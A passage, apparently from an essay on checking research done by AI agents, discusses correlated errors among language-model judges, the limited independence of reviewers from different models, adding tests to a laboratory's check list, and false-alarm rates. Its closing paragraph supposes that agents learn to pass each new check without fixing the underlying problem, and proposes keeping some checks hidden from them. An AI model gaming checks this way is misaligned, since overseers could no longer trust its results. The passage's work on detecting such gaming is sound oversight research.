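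Choosing different models doesn't remove the correlation. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and the paper's prediction that errors would be more strongly correlated within a model family or prompt style mostly failed. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. By the formula, two judges that differ only in seed are worth about 1.45 independent judges, and two different models are worth about 1.6. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tried a different kind of AI judge and found that language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Looking for contradictions between models can't solve this either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that shared errors don't produce contradictions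 if they are internally consistent.

All this evidence comes from judges that grade answers. The errors of reviewers that rerun experiments may be less correlated. Using another company's model requires an extra subscription and may mean a weaker reviewer. These drawbacks are small enough to make it worthwhile, but a laboratory shouldn't count two such reviewers as two independent opinions.

Finally, each new test should go on the laboratory's list of routine or adapted checks. A commenter on Bowkis and colleagues' paper who works on verifying physical AI systems says this is normal practice in that field, and that many failures are checked for routinely once someone has found them. In the example, suppose a new test makes 5 of the 15 unknown flaws known, and the checks then catch those 80% of the time. The share of flawed studies among those that pass falls from 27% to 23%, nearly as much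 as if all the old checks were perfect.

A longer list of checks produces more false alarms. If each check wrongly fails 1% of sound studies and the errors are independent, about 10% of sound studies will fail at least one of ten checks, and about 40% will fail at least one of 50. A laboratory with a long list therefore has to treat a single failed check as a reason to look more closely, which takes more expert time. Agents may also learn to satisfy each new check without fixing the underlying problem. Keeping a few checks out of the agents' training and instructions might reveal this, since a study that passes only the checks the agent knew about is suspect.
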